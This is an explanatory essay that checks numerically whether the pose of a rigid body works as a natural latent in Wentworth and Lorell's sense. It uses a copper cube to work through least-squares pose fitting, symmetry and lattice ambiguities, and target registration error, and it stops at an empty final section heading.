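# The pose of a rigid body as a redundantly encoded latent variable

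## The claim that each part of a solid records its position and orientation

The pose of a solid object is its position and orientation at one moment. Someone who can see only one leg of a chair can usually work out where the rest of the chair is and which way it faces, and someone who can see only the backrest will reach the same answer. Each sizeable part of the object therefore records the same few numbers, which describe the pose of the whole.

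John Wentworth and David Lorell use this as a standard example in their theory of natural latents, which concerns the variables that very different observers would end up using to describe the same world. The theory grew out of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours them. If the hypothesis holds anywhere, it should hold for solid objects. The example is easy to state, but nobody seems to have checked it numerically.

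### Six numbers and a stored shape

A rigid body is an idealised object whose particles keep constant distances from one another. To describe its position and orientation, one picks a reference placement and gives the translation and rotation that would carry the body from there to its current placement. The body need never have been in the reference placement. *Continuity-Preserving Convolutional Autoencoders for Learning Continuous Latent Dynamical Models from Images* (2025) uses this description for objects moving on a flat plane.

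In symbols, let rᵢ be the place of particle i in the reference placement, R a rotation and t a translation. The particle is now at

xᵢ = R rᵢ + t.

In three dimensions, the translation takes three numbers and the rotation takes three more, two for the direction of the axis and one for the angle turned about it. Placing the body particle by particle also takes six. The first particle can go anywhere, so it takes three numbers. The second must lie on a sphere around the first, so it takes two. A third particle, off the line through the first two, can only rotate about that line, so it takes one. The positions of these three particles determine the positions of all the others.

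The list of all the rᵢ is the reference shape, or geometry. For a real object the list is very long, but it stays the same as the object moves, so an observer has to learn it only once.

### Redundancy and mediation

An observed variable is one that the user of a model can measure directly, such as the positions of the particles in one part of a chair. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that the model uses to explain the observed ones. The chair's pose is a latent, which people infer from the legs and slats they see.

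The observed parts are X₁, …, Xₙ, and Λ is a latent variable. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) sets two conditions on Λ.

Redundancy requires that an observer can work out Λ from each part alone. For every part j there is some function fⱼ with Λ = fⱼ(Xⱼ). Real cases meet this only approximately, so the working version is

H(Λ | Xⱼ) ≤ ε for every j.

H is the conditional entropy, the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after an observer has seen part j, and this remainder is called the redundancy error. It is measured in bits; one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. This kind of entropy suits variables with discrete values, but a pose varies continuously, so anyone applying the formula to a solid must first round the pose to some step size. A finer step makes the condition harder to meet.

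Mediation requires that the parts be statistically independent once Λ is known:

P[X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] × … × P[Xₙ | Λ].

Λ must then account for anything two parts have in common. The mediation error is the distance in bits (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the true distribution and one that factors in this way. With only two parts, it equals the information each still carries about the other after Λ is known. A latent that satisfies both conditions, exactly or approximately, is a natural latent.

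Wentworth and Lorell illustrate natural latents with a pair of drawings. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She copies the sheet, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The green lines are a natural latent over the two finished pictures because anyone can read them off either picture, and someone who already knows them learns nothing more about Bob's picture from Alice's.

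The green lines work as the latent because they contain everything the two pictures share and nothing else. Other candidates fail. The green lines in the left half of the sheet satisfy redundancy, since both pictures contain them, but they don't account for how the right halves match. Alice's whole picture satisfies mediation, since it explains everything the two pictures share, but it fails redundancy because nobody can reconstruct her purple lines from Bob's sheet.

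The definition of redundancy given so far is often too strict. One roll of a biased die gives very little information about the bias, but any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give nearly as much as the full set. Weak redundancy covers this case by requiring only that Λ can still be worked out when any one part is ignored, or H(Λ | X₋ⱼ) ≤ ε for every j, where X₋ⱼ is all the parts except j.

The two versions can differ widely. In *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, Wentworth and Lorell took a single random number and 24 noisy readings of it, each with an independent error about half the size of the number's spread. Ignoring one reading lost 0.030 bits of information about the number. Relying on one reading alone lost 2.14 bits, which makes the uncertainty about the number roughly four times as large as with all 24. (These losses compare a subset of the readings with the full set, a slightly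 different measure from H.) The usual remedy is to group the observations. The first 500 rolls of the die and the last 500 each give a decent estimate of the bias, so the stronger condition holds between the two batches. For a solid, this means using compact chunks of many atoms instead of single atoms.

Both conditions are useful because Wentworth and Lorell proved that an observer can compute a natural latent from any other latent that fully explains what the same parts have in common.

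### From a gear to a chair

The first solid object discussed in this line of work was a gear, in Wentworth's 2020 essay *Anatomy of a Gear*. In it, he asks why people model a gearbox as a set of gears rather than as one lump or as individual atoms. His answer starts with a small patch of metal on a turning gear. The vibrations of neighbouring atoms are correlated, but the correlation typically fades over a short distance, so detailed knowledge of one patch is nearly useless for predicting a patch on the far side of the gear.

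The average motion of the atoms in a patch is the exception, because it gives an estimate of the gear's rotation speed. That speed helps predict the motion of every other patch, and of the other gears in the box, because they mesh. A patch of n atoms has 3n velocity components, but this one number can replace them all when predicting how distant metal moves.

The same essay extends the idea to tables, hammers, stones and most other stiff things, for which the summary grows from one number to the position, orientation and motion of the whole object. Wentworth also describes limits to this approach. Predicting the sound an object makes when struck requires its vibrations, which the summary leaves out. Cloth moves in so many ways that the atoms in one spot reveal little about those elsewhere beyond what the cloth is made of. A rope has a short summary in some settings, such as a pulley, but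 not in others. Wentworth ends by asking readers how temperature fits into the gearbox example. The question challenges the one-number summary because the patches of a gear normally have about the same temperature, which rotation speed does not capture.

*Abstractions as Redundant Information*, a later essay by Wentworth, turns the gear example into a procedure. It starts with the positions and velocities of the atoms in many patches of the gear's surface, each a few nanometres across and containing a hundred or so atoms. Each step discards the data for one randomly chosen patch and draws new data from the probability distribution conditional on the remaining patches. After many repetitions, information about the vibrations of individual atoms is lost, because the other patches don't preserve it. The rotation speed is preserved, because each redrawn patch has to turn with the rest.

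Wentworth treats any information that survives as redundant, and sketches a proof that far-apart pieces are independent given all of that information. If the gear's rotation is the only information that survives, then by this argument it is both redundant and a mediator between far-apart pieces. The proof concerns infinitely large systems. Wentworth aimed for "physics-level rigor" and expected the proof to contain subtle errors.

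A hundred atoms are too few to reveal much about the rotation in one snapshot. At room temperature an iron atom moves back and forth at roughly 200 metres per second along any given direction. The average over a hundred atoms is still off by about 20 metres per second, while the rim of a gear with a 5 cm radius, turning ten times a second, moves at about 3. With 45 million atoms the error drops to about one per cent of the rim speed, and a cube of iron with that many atoms is only about 80 nanometres wide. The argument therefore works for tiny patches, but not for "any little patch", because the patch has to be above a minimum size. There is no reason to expect the pose to be different in that respect.

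Wentworth and Lorell later moved the example to a wooden chair, with pose in place of rotation speed. Their version is in words, but the geometry behind it is short enough to write out. Suppose that in the reference shape a certain leg has orientation A and position a, and that an observer now finds that leg with orientation B and position b. If the chair as a whole has undergone a rotation R and a translation t, then

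B = RA and b = Ra + t.

The observer knows the part's reference orientation A and position a from the chair's geometry, and sees its current orientation B and position b. Solving for the chair's pose gives R = BA⁻¹ and t = b − Ra. The seat has reference values A′ and a′, so its orientation must be RA′ and its position Ra′ + t, though the observer has not seen it. Starting from the seat or the backrest would have given the same R and t, so the parts encode the pose redundantly.

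The mediation half of the claim concerns what remains uncertain about the parts once the pose is known. In a perfectly rigid chair, nothing does, because the pose determines the place of every part. Both conditions then hold with zero error, which makes the claim true but slightly trivial. In a real chair the parts also vibrate a little, and Wentworth and Lorell rely on how people typically model these small vibrations, which is as roughly independent given the chair's pose.

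The argument depends heavily on that step, which fits an idealized model of a chair better than a real one. In a real chair, a rap on one leg travels to the backrest. Wentworth and Lorell grant that acoustics or heat flow might call for a more accurate model, and they suggest treating both as background, so that pose is a natural latent *given* the acoustics and the temperature. The theory allows this, but the change weakens the claim, since pose alone no longer accounts for everything the parts share, and an observer must also keep track of the background variables.

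The chair's geometry is another latent, shared across times rather than across regions of space. The observed variables are the whole chair at different times, such as noon today and next Tuesday. The geometry is redundant because an observer can determine it from the chair at any one of those times. For mediation, Wentworth and Lorell assume that the positions of the chair's components at well-separated times are independent once the geometry is known. This assumption is reasonable for a chair that people move throughout the day, but it fails for one that stays in the same corner for a month, because its pose on Monday then predicts its pose on Friday very well.

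The pose argument depends on the geometry latent. Observers who see only a leg can recover the chair's pose if they already know how the leg fits into the chair. Otherwise, they can recover only the leg's pose. To know how the leg fits, they must have seen the rest of the chair, or an identical chair, at some other time.

On this account, a chair is a single coherent object because it has both latents, and describing it as one becomes less useful as the assumptions behind either latent hold less well. Wentworth and Lorell apply the same reasoning to a gas that cools until it solidifies. In the gas, each region carries information about the temperature and pressure of the others. Once the gas has become a reasonably stiff solid, each piece carries information about the solid's position and orientation, and the material has a lasting geometry, which the gas lacked. The phase change introduces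 new latents and changes the values of the old ones.

### The missing calculation

All of these treatments are informal. Wentworth and Lorell set out the theory in full in 2025 and illustrated it with a gas in equilibrium, a biased die and a Markov chain (a system that moves at random from state to state) in which one component of the state persists while the rest is soon scrambled. Their one worked numerical example is about coin flips, and the paper does not discuss rigid bodies.

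The closest work since then is a series of 2026 essays on Gaussian variables, which have bell-shaped distributions and for which the errors have exact formulas. One of them, *two classical answers to what do two variables share*, uses older results in information theory to show that most distributions have no exact natural latent. To see why, suppose two observers each estimate the position of the same solid block from different chunks of it and round to the nearest micrometre. However good their estimates, they will sometimes write down different numbers because the true position lies close to a rounding boundary.

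*approximate natural latents have exact prices* works out how small the errors can be. For two Gaussian views with correlation ρ, a latent that explains all of their agreement must have a redundancy error of at least ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits for at least one of the views. This bound approaches half a bit as the views become nearly identical, because a second view as good as the first doubles the data, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds half a bit of information, however precise the estimate already was. A latent that leaves a little of the agreement unexplained can have a much smaller redundancy error.

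The series uses a looser measure of redundancy than the entropy condition does. It measures only how much one view would add about the latent for someone who has already seen the other. Lorell's *redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, a computer-checked proof from August 2026, relates the looser standard to the stricter one up to a constant factor, which is currently large.

The series' *Introduction* calls the Gaussian setting an easy toy case and says that the universe is not even approximately Gaussian. A crystal at moderate temperature is one of the better exceptions, because the forces on its atoms are close to those of ideal springs, and springs in thermal equilibrium have Gaussian displacements. The series' tools may therefore suit a solid rather well, but nobody appears to have published the calculation for one.

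### A copper cube

The calculation is far easier for a cube of pure copper with 1 cm sides, at room temperature (about 300 kelvin), than for a chair. Chairs have joints and grain, and no two are alike, whereas physicists have measured nearly all the properties of copper that the argument needs.

Copper has a density of 8.96 grams per cubic centimetre and a molar mass of 63.55 grams, so the cube weighs about 9 grams and contains

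(8.96 / 63.55) × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 8.5 × 10²² atoms.

Listing their positions at one moment takes three numbers each, some 2.5 × 10²³ in all. The pose takes six.

Whether the chair argument holds for this cube depends on several details it left vague. An observer must be able to compute all six numbers from each part, so a part cannot be a single atom, which has no orientation. The computed values will have finite precision, which presumably depends on the part's size and location. Heat keeps the atoms moving, partly in elastic modes, patterns of vibration in which many particles move together, so distant parts may not be independent. The cube expands when heated and bends under load, which makes its reference shape slightly wrong. Its parts also share a temperature and a composition, which are not part of the pose.

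With figures for all of that, we can state the redundancy and mediation errors in bits and work out what the theorem guarantees for errors of that size. Two further questions do not depend on copper: whether learning systems identify the pose without being told to, and how much a lump of metal has in common with a dog, a rope or a cloud.

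## Choosing the parts and recovering the pose from some of them

In the chair argument, we assumed that an observer who looks at a leg can see its orientation. A copper atom has a position but no orientation, so the orientation of a part of the cube has to come from the positions of several atoms. Three atoms are enough if they don't lie on one line and the observer knows which three they are. Most of the difficulty with the cube comes from these two conditions.

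### Three particles

The three particles have places r₁, r₂ and r₃ in the reference shape, and the observer finds them at x₁, x₂ and x₃. Subtracting the first particle's place from the other two removes the translation:

a = r₂ − r₁ and b = r₃ − r₁ in the reference shape,

a′ = x₂ − x₁ = Ra and b′ = x₃ − x₁ = Rb in the observation.

The cross product a × b is a vector at right angles to both a and b. A rotation carries it along with them, so R(a × b) = a′ × b′. Because the particles aren't on one line, the vectors a, b and a × b point in three independent directions, and every other vector is some combination of them. Only one rotation sends all three to the places observed. With the vectors written as the columns of a matrix, it is

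R = [a′, b′, a′ × b′] [a, b, a × b]⁻¹, and then t = x₁ − Rr₁.

This is the chair formula R = BA⁻¹ again, with A and B built from atoms. *Closed-form solution of absolute orientation using unit quaternions* (Horn, 1987) gives a tidier version. It puts the origin at the first point, runs the x axis through the second, sets the y axis at right angles to the x axis in the plane of all three points, and gets the z axis from the right-hand rule. Doing this in each set of coordinates gives two sets of axes, and R is the rotation that carries one set onto the other.

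Three particles have nine coordinates, and the reference shape gives the three distances between them, which leaves six independent numbers, as many as the pose has.

Distances alone also allow a mirror image, because a fourth atom at known distances from the first three could sit on either side of their plane. An observer can discard the mirror image because no motion turns a left-handed body into a right-handed one, but a fitting program needs an explicit step to do so.

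With exact data, three particles that don't lie on one line are enough to determine the pose, and more particles add no information about it. Radak, Scheunert and Fitzek (2025), in *Closed-Form Solution of Wahba's Problem for Pairwise Similar Quaternions*, prove that extra data are redundant in this way for sets of vectors. Many rotations carry a single vector onto its observed image, because the body can still spin about that vector. A second vector that isn't parallel to the first leaves only one possible rotation, and further vectors don't change it. Three atoms supply the two vectors. If we could measure copper atoms exactly and tell them apart, we could divide the cube into about 2.8 × 10²² triples and get the same pose from almost any of them.

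### Fitting many noisy particles

Real measurements have errors, and then the three-particle recipe doesn't even give a definite answer. Horn points out that renumbering the three points changes the rotation that comes out. The usual remedy is to take as many particles as possible and look for the R and t that make the total squared error,

Σ |Rrᵢ + t − xᵢ|²,

as small as possible.

Several fields needed to solve this problem. Grace Wahba posed the rotation part in 1965 for spacecraft. Engineers infer a spacecraft's orientation from the directions of the Sun, the stars or the Earth's magnetic field, and *Statistical Attitude Determination* (Markley) reviews the many algorithms that followed Wahba's work. Crystallographers want to lay a fragment of a molecule over its image in a standard orientation, a task described in *Measurement of rotations and strains from coordinates* (Diamond, 2006).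 W. Kabsch published a solution for them in 1976. Horn's intended applications were aerial photographs and robot arms.

*A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* (Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall, 2019) sets out the modern form of Kabsch's procedure. The procedure has five steps, given here in the notation used so far.

1. Average the reference positions to get their centroid r̄, and average the observed positions to get x̄. Subtract these, leaving sᵢ = rᵢ − r̄ and yᵢ = xᵢ − x̄.
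2. Form the 3 × 3 matrix M = Σ sᵢyᵢᵀ. Each of its nine entries adds up the products of one reference coordinate and one observed coordinate. Divided by the number of particles, M is the covariance matrix between the two sets of positions.
3. Take the singular value decomposition M = VSWᵀ. V and W are each a rotation or a reflection, and S has three non-negative numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
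4. Check for a reflection. If the determinant of VW is positive, let D be the identity matrix. If it is negative, change the last diagonal entry of D to −1.
5. The rotation is R = WDVᵀ and the translation is t = x̄ − Rr̄.

The first step works because the best motion always carries one centroid onto the other. If a candidate motion of n particles misses the observed centroid by a distance d, then, as Lawrence and colleagues show, sliding it into place lowers the total squared error by exactly nd². That leaves only the rotation to find. Multiplying out the square gives

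Σ |Rsᵢ − yᵢ|² = Σ |sᵢ|² + Σ |yᵢ|² − 2 tr(RM),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best rotation is the one with the largest tr(RM). This trace equals tr(WᵀRVS), and no diagonal entry of WᵀRV can exceed 1, so the trace can't exceed σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃. Choosing R = WVᵀ reaches that limit. When WVᵀ turns out to be a reflection, the best true rotation reaches σ₁ + σ₂ − σ₃, which is why step 4 changes the sign belonging to the smallest singular value. Most of the work in the proof goes into showing that no rotation can do better than that.

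Horn's method arranges the same nine sums in a symmetric 4 × 4 matrix. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue (the direction that the matrix stretches most) is a unit quaternion, four numbers that encode the axis and angle of the rotation. Horn's method works only in three dimensions, whereas Kabsch's extends to any number (*Optimal alignment of Lorentz orientation and generalization to matrix Lie groups*, 2025). Both methods work for a copper cube, which rotates in three dimensions.

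Both methods reduce the data to twelve numbers, the nine sums in M and the three coordinates of the observed centroid, however many atoms a chunk contains. This loses no useful information about the pose, at least when the errors are Gaussian, independent and equally large in every direction. Least squares then gives the maximum-likelihood pose, the one that makes the observed positions most probable. When some particles have larger errors than others, Markley weights each by the inverse of its variance so that the fit still gives the maximum-likelihood pose.

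### The corners of the cube

In this example, the labelled particles are the eight corners of the copper cube. The origin of the reference shape is at the cube's centre, and all lengths are in millimetres. The cube has turned 36.87° about the vertical axis (cosine 0.8, sine 0.6), and its centre has moved to (20, 10, 5). Someone then measures the corners with errors of 0.1 to 0.3 mm.

| Corner | Reference position | Measured position |
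|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5, 5) | (21.2, 16.9, 10.0) |
| 2 | (−5, 5, 5) | (12.9, 11.2, 10.0) |
| 3 | (−5, −5, 5) | (19.1, 2.8, 10.0) |
| 4 | (5, −5, 5) | (26.7, 9.1, 10.0) |
| 5 | (5, 5, −5) | (20.8, 17.1, 0.0) |
| 6 | (−5, 5, −5) | (13.1, 11.1, 0.0) |
| 7 | (−5, −5, −5) | (18.9, 2.8, 0.0) |
| 8 | (5, −5, −5) | (27.1, 9.0, 0.0) |

These errors are slightly artificial because they are all horizontal and add up to the same total on the top face as on the bottom. This keeps the estimated cube from tilting and lets readers check the result with a pocket calculator.

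With all eight corners, the centroids are (0, 0, 0) and (19.975, 10, 5), and the matrix is

```
        159   121     0
M  =   −119   163     0
          0     0   200
```

Its singular values are 203.0, 200.0 and 198.6. The determinant of VW is positive, so step 4 changes nothing. Because the only rotation is about the vertical, the angle also follows from tan θ = (121 + 119) / (159 + 163) = 0.745, which gives θ = 36.70°. The estimate is off by 0.17° in angle and 0.025 mm in position.

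Now suppose the observer can see only the top face, corners 1 to 4. The centroids become (0, 0, 5) and (19.975, 10, 10), and the matrix is

```
        79.5   60.0    0
M  =   −58.5   81.0    0
           0      0    0
```

The estimated angle is 36.44°, which is off by 0.43°. The translation is the same as before because the errors cancel.

The third singular value is now zero because the four corners of one face lie in a plane. A decomposition program may return either sign for the vertical direction, and a cube and its mirror image fit the four measured corners equally well. Step 4 rules out the wrong sign, which would place the rest of the cube above the measured face, with its far corners at a height of 20 mm instead of 0.

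The observer can use the top face alone to predict where the four hidden corners are. For example, the predicted position of corner 8 is (26.97, 8.95, 0.0), and its true position is (27, 9, 0). All four predictions are within 0.08 mm of the true positions, closer than the direct measurements of the same corners. An observer who saw only the bottom face would get an angle of 36.95°, so the two observers would disagree by half a degree. The next section describes how this disagreement shrinks with the number of atoms and the size of the chunk.

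### Atoms, chunks and scattered subsets

If the parts are single atoms, only weak redundancy holds. An observer can ignore one of the 8.5 × 10²² atoms and lose almost no information about the pose, but still has to look at all the others. This is much weaker than the redundancy in the chair example, where a single leg is enough to recover the pose.

A part must have at least three atoms to determine the pose, and in practice parts have far more. The patches in *Abstractions as Redundant Information* have about a hundred atoms each, which gives about 300 position coordinates, fifty times the six needed to specify the pose.

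Whether the atoms of a part sit together or lie scattered through the cube matters only when the data are noisy. A scattered part then gives a better estimate of the orientation, because the same error in an atom's position rotates the estimate less when the atoms are far apart. If redundancy were the only consideration, scattered parts would therefore be the better choice.

Mediation holds better when the parts are compact chunks. Suppose we assign each atom of the copper cube to one of two halves by tossing a coin. Only about one atom in 4,000 would have all twelve of its nearest neighbours in its own half. Neighbouring atoms push on one another as they vibrate, so the two halves would share a vast amount of detail about the vibrations that the pose doesn't contain. Compact chunks share much less because they touch only along their boundaries, and chunks with gaps between them don't touch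 at all.

Wentworth and Lorell choose well-separated chunks for this reason in their examples of magnets and gases, and they expect that many different ways of cutting up a system will give approximately the same latent. This is true for the pose of an ideal rigid body, because every chunk with three labelled atoms that don't lie on a line gives the same R and t. Compact chunks are also closer to what people see when they look at one end of an object.

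### Observers without the reference shape

The procedure needs the reference positions as input. An observer who doesn't have them can instead use the positions of the same chunk's atoms measured at an earlier time. In a rigid body, every atom's later position is R times its earlier position plus t, with the same R and t for all atoms, so the fit gives the motion of the whole cube between the two measurements.

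Two people can therefore each watch a different chunk, know nothing about the rest of the cube, and still agree on how the cube has moved, as long as they use the same coordinate axes and look at the same two moments. They need the full geometry only to locate the unseen parts or to state the pose relative to an agreed reference placement. The cube's motion is easier to recover than its pose, a distinction missing from the informal versions of the argument.

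### Particles on a line

A row of atoms never fixes the pose, however long it is, because turning the cube about the row leaves every atom in it where it was. For a row, M in the fitting procedure has only one singular value above zero. In general, a set of atoms fixes the pose exactly when σ₂ + σ₃ is greater than zero, with σ₃ counted as negative if step 4 changed its sign. The sum is 398.6 for the eight corners, 98.7 for the top face and zero for a row.

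The same ambiguity appears in the quaternion methods when the two largest eigenvalues of the 4 × 4 matrix become equal, and infinitely many rotations fit equally well. Markley attributes this to the data, which aren't sufficient to determine a unique orientation, rather than to the method. A nearly straight chunk, such as a thin sliver from one edge of the cube, passes the test but gives a poor estimate of the angle about its long axis.

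### When the particles have no labels

So far the observer has known which entry in the reference shape each particle matches. Without labels, the observer must also work out the matching, and the eight corners alone can be paired with the eight reference positions in 40,320 ways.

*Least-Squares Transformations between Point-Sets* describes one way to avoid trying every pairing of points. The method replaces each point of one set with a small Gaussian blur and calculates, for each point of the other set, the probability that it came from each blur. The probabilities then weight a least-squares fit. The Coherent Point Drift algorithm uses this procedure as one of its steps. Methods of this kind work well on irregular shapes, where a wrong pairing leaves large errors.

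The corner measurements can't determine which corner is which on a plain cube, because 24 of the 40,320 possible pairings fit equally well. Any of the six faces can be on top, and the cube can then sit in any of four positions about the vertical. With the noisy corner measurements above, the 24 fits have exactly the same total squared error, so more careful measurement wouldn't help.

Smooth, round objects leave even more of the pose undetermined. An observer can find the position of a plain sphere but not its orientation. For a plain cylinder, an observer can find five of the six numbers, but not the angle about its axis, and can't tell one end from the other. Labelled atoms inside either object would fix the pose as usual.

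A perfect crystal of identical atoms is the hardest case. Copper atoms sit in a repeating lattice, and shifting the whole lattice by one step, 0.256 nanometres at the shortest, moves every atom to a site that another atom occupied. A chunk from deep inside the cube therefore looks the same as one a single step or ten million steps away. From the chunk we can work out the lattice's position to within a fraction of a step, but not where in the cube the chunk lies, just as a clock's minute hand alone gives the minutes but not the hour.

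How much of the pose a chunk leaves undetermined depends on whether the chunk reaches the cube's surface. The table compares an observer who sees only a smooth outer surface with one who sees every atom but can't tell the atoms apart. It assumes the cube is a single perfect crystal whose lattice lines up with the cube's faces.

| Location of the chunk | Numbers left free, smooth surface only | Possible shifts, identical atoms visible |
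|---|---|---|
| Interior | all six | 8.5 × 10²² |
| Middle of a face | three (two slides and a spin) | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Along an edge | one (a slide) | 2.8 × 10⁷ |
| Corner | none | 1 |

The cube has 24 orientations, so each number of shifts must also be multiplied by 24. That gives about 2 × 10²⁴ possible poses for the interior chunk and still leaves 24 for a chunk at a corner.

Cutting the cube with its faces askew to the lattice would remove the ambiguity among those 24 orientations. A corner chunk would then show the directions of both the faces and the lattice, and in general only one of the 24 orientations would match both.

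### Putting labels where observers can find them

The lattice shifts make redundancy fail, but the 24 orientations don't. Nobody can tell the 24 orientations of an unmarked, symmetrical cube apart, even with the whole cube in view, so it is sensible to treat them as one value of the latent. A corner chunk then gives all there is to know about the latent. The cube's position does have a definite value, because anyone who sees the whole cube can see where its faces are, but an interior chunk of perfect crystal doesn't contain that value.

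Scratching one corner makes the 24 orientations distinguishable, but only to observers who can see the scratch. Someone looking at the opposite corner still can't tell them apart, so their chunk now lacks information about the whole cube's orientation. For the full pose to be redundant, every chunk needs its own distinguishing marks, and the reference shape must include them.

Ordinary copper has plenty of landmarks. It usually consists of many small crystals, or grains, often some tens of micrometres across and each with its own lattice direction. A chunk a millimetre wide therefore contains thousands of grain boundaries, in a pattern very unlikely to recur elsewhere. Even a single crystal commonly has dislocations (lines along which the lattice is misaligned) every ten micrometres or so. Missing atoms are less useful as landmarks, because the gaps move through the metal at room temperature.

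Isotopes could make it possible to recover the pose from much smaller chunks. About 69 per cent of natural copper atoms are copper-63 and the rest are copper-65, mixed at random. Two unrelated sites hold the same isotope with a probability of about 0.57, so a chunk of n atoms matches any given wrong place in the cube with a probability of about 0.57ⁿ. For 110 atoms, the expected number of false matches among all 2 × 10²⁴ candidate poses is below one in a hundred. In principle, the isotopes in a patch about the size of those in the gear example are enough to identify its place in a perfect crystal. The observer would need an isotope map of the entire cube, which would take up more than nine zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10²¹ bytes).

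An easier way to keep track of the atoms is to follow them. Copper atoms almost never change places at room temperature, so someone who knew where a chunk belonged and has watched it since still knows which atom is which. They must look often enough that the cube never moves more than half a lattice step between observations. If the cube slides at one millimetre per second, they must look about eight million times a second.

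## Working out how precise the recovered pose is

Two observers who measured opposite faces of the copper cube disagreed about its orientation by half a degree. The disagreement they should expect depends on how noisy each measurement is, how many particles they measure and how widely those particles are spread. We assume for now that every measured position has an independent random error, with the same standard deviation σ along each axis. This is a simplification, because atoms in a solid push on their neighbours, which makes their errors correlated.

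### Errors in position and orientation

The fit places the cube by averaging the measured positions, so their errors partly cancel. Along each axis, N independent errors with variance σ² add up to a total with variance Nσ². Dividing the total by N divides its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The centroid's error along each axis therefore has standard deviation σ/√N, and its expected squared error over all three axes is 3σ²/N. A hundred times as many particles make the typical error ten times smaller. The arrangement of the particles does not affect this result, as *A Constraint-Driven Automated Framework for Optimizing Multi-Tool Fiducial Configurations in Surgical Navigation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows in its derivation for the reflective markers on surgical tools.

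For orientation, the arrangement does matter. Take an axis through the centroid and a particle at distance ρ from it. If the measurement puts the particle too far round the axis by a small distance e, the particle appears to have turned through a false angle of e/ρ. Least squares averages these angles over all the particles, with weights proportional to ρ², and the average has a standard deviation of

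σ / (√N f),

where f is the root-mean-square distance of the particles from the axis. Doubling the spread reduces the angular error as much as quadrupling the number of particles does.

In the corner example, the horizontal errors had a typical size of 0.15 mm along each axis. The four corners of a face are 7.07 mm from the vertical axis, so an observer of one face should expect an angular error of 0.15 / (2 × 7.07) radians, or about 0.6°. Two independent estimates with this precision typically differ by √2 times as much, about 0.9°. The two observers happened to agree slightly better than that, differing by half a degree.

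### The error at a distant point

An observer who sees one part of a rigid body usually wants to know where another part is. The error in that estimate combines the errors in position and orientation. The same problem arises in image-guided surgery, where a computer aligns a scan of the patient's head with the actual head by matching a few markers, often screws in the skull, that are visible in both. The surgeon then operates on a target deep inside the head, where there are no markers.

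The standard formula for the error at the target comes from Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998), in *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*:

⟨TRE²⟩ ≈ (⟨FLE²⟩ / N) × (1 + ⅓ Σₖ dₖ²/fₖ²).

- TRE, the target registration error, is the distance between the target's true position and the position that the fit gives for it.
- FLE, the fiducial localisation error, is the distance between a marker's true and measured positions. With noise σ along each axis, ⟨FLE²⟩ = 3σ².
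- The angle brackets stand for the average over many repetitions.
- N is the number of markers.
- The index k runs over the three principal axes of the marker layout, which are perpendicular lines through its centroid, chosen so that the errors in rotation about them are uncorrelated.
- dₖ is the target's distance from axis k.
- fₖ is the root-mean-square distance of the markers from the same axis.

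The formula follows from the two results above. The 1 in the brackets comes from the position error, 3σ²/N. An angular error about axis k moves the target sideways by that angle times dₖ, which adds σ²dₖ²/(Nfₖ²) to the squared error. Adding the terms for the three axes to the position error and factoring out 3σ²/N gives the formula. It is approximate because it treats the rotation errors as small, which requires the noise to be much smaller than the distances between markers.

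Suppose a surgeon places four markers at the corners of a square with 10 cm sides on top of a patient's head, and the target is 8 cm directly below the centre of the square. The localisation error is 1 mm. For the two principal axes that lie in the square, d is 80 mm and f is 50 mm. The third axis passes through the target, so its d is zero. The expected squared error is

(1/4) × (1 + ⅓ × 2 × 80²/50²) = 0.68 mm²,

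which is a root-mean-square error of 0.82 mm. At the centre of the square it would be 0.50 mm. If the surgeon instead squeezes the four markers into a square with 4 cm sides, the error at the target rises to 1.7 mm, and it would take about 17 markers with that narrow spread to get back to 0.82 mm.

### From one corner of the cube to the other

Now suppose an observer sees a cubic chunk with side a at one corner of the copper cube and wants to predict the position of the diagonally opposite corner. For particles that fill a cube evenly, f² is a²/6 about any axis through the centre. With L for the side of the whole cube, the formula becomes

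⟨TRE²⟩ ≈ (⟨FLE²⟩ / N) × (1 + 12(L − a/2)²/a²).

For a chunk with 1 mm sides, the second bracket is 1,084, so the far corner's error is 33 times the error in the chunk's position. If the same number of atoms were spread evenly through the whole cube, the far corner's error would be only twice the error in their average position.

The table uses a σ of 10 picometres (a picometre is 10⁻¹² m), close to the size of a copper atom's thermal motion at room temperature. Its figures apply to an observer who knows which atoms they are looking at.

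| Side of chunk | Atoms | Error in the chunk's position | Error at the far corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 nm | 100 | 1.7 pm | 0.06 mm |
| 10 nm | 85,000 | 0.06 pm | 0.2 µm |
| 100 nm | 8.5 × 10⁷ | 0.002 pm | 0.7 nm |
| 1 µm | 8.5 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ pm | 2 pm |
| 1 mm | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ pm | 6 × 10⁻⁸ pm |

For small chunks, the error at the far corner is proportional to a^(−5/2), where a is the chunk's side length. A smaller chunk has fewer atoms, which contributes a factor of a^(−3/2), and its atoms are less spread out, which contributes a factor of a^(−1). Halving the side makes the error about 5.7 times larger.

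The estimate in the first row is surprisingly precise. A patch of a hundred atoms was far too small to reveal a gear's rotation speed in one snapshot, but it gives the cube's orientation to within a fraction of a degree, because thermal motion displaces an atom by only a few per cent of the distance to its neighbour. A part still has a minimum size, which depends on how precise the prediction has to be. To place the far corner to within one atomic spacing, the part must be about 150 nanometres wide.

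The error in the last row is tens of thousands of times smaller than a proton, which is absurd because no real object has a corner defined that sharply. The arithmetic is correct, so the assumption of independent errors must be wrong.

### Measurements on phantoms and patients

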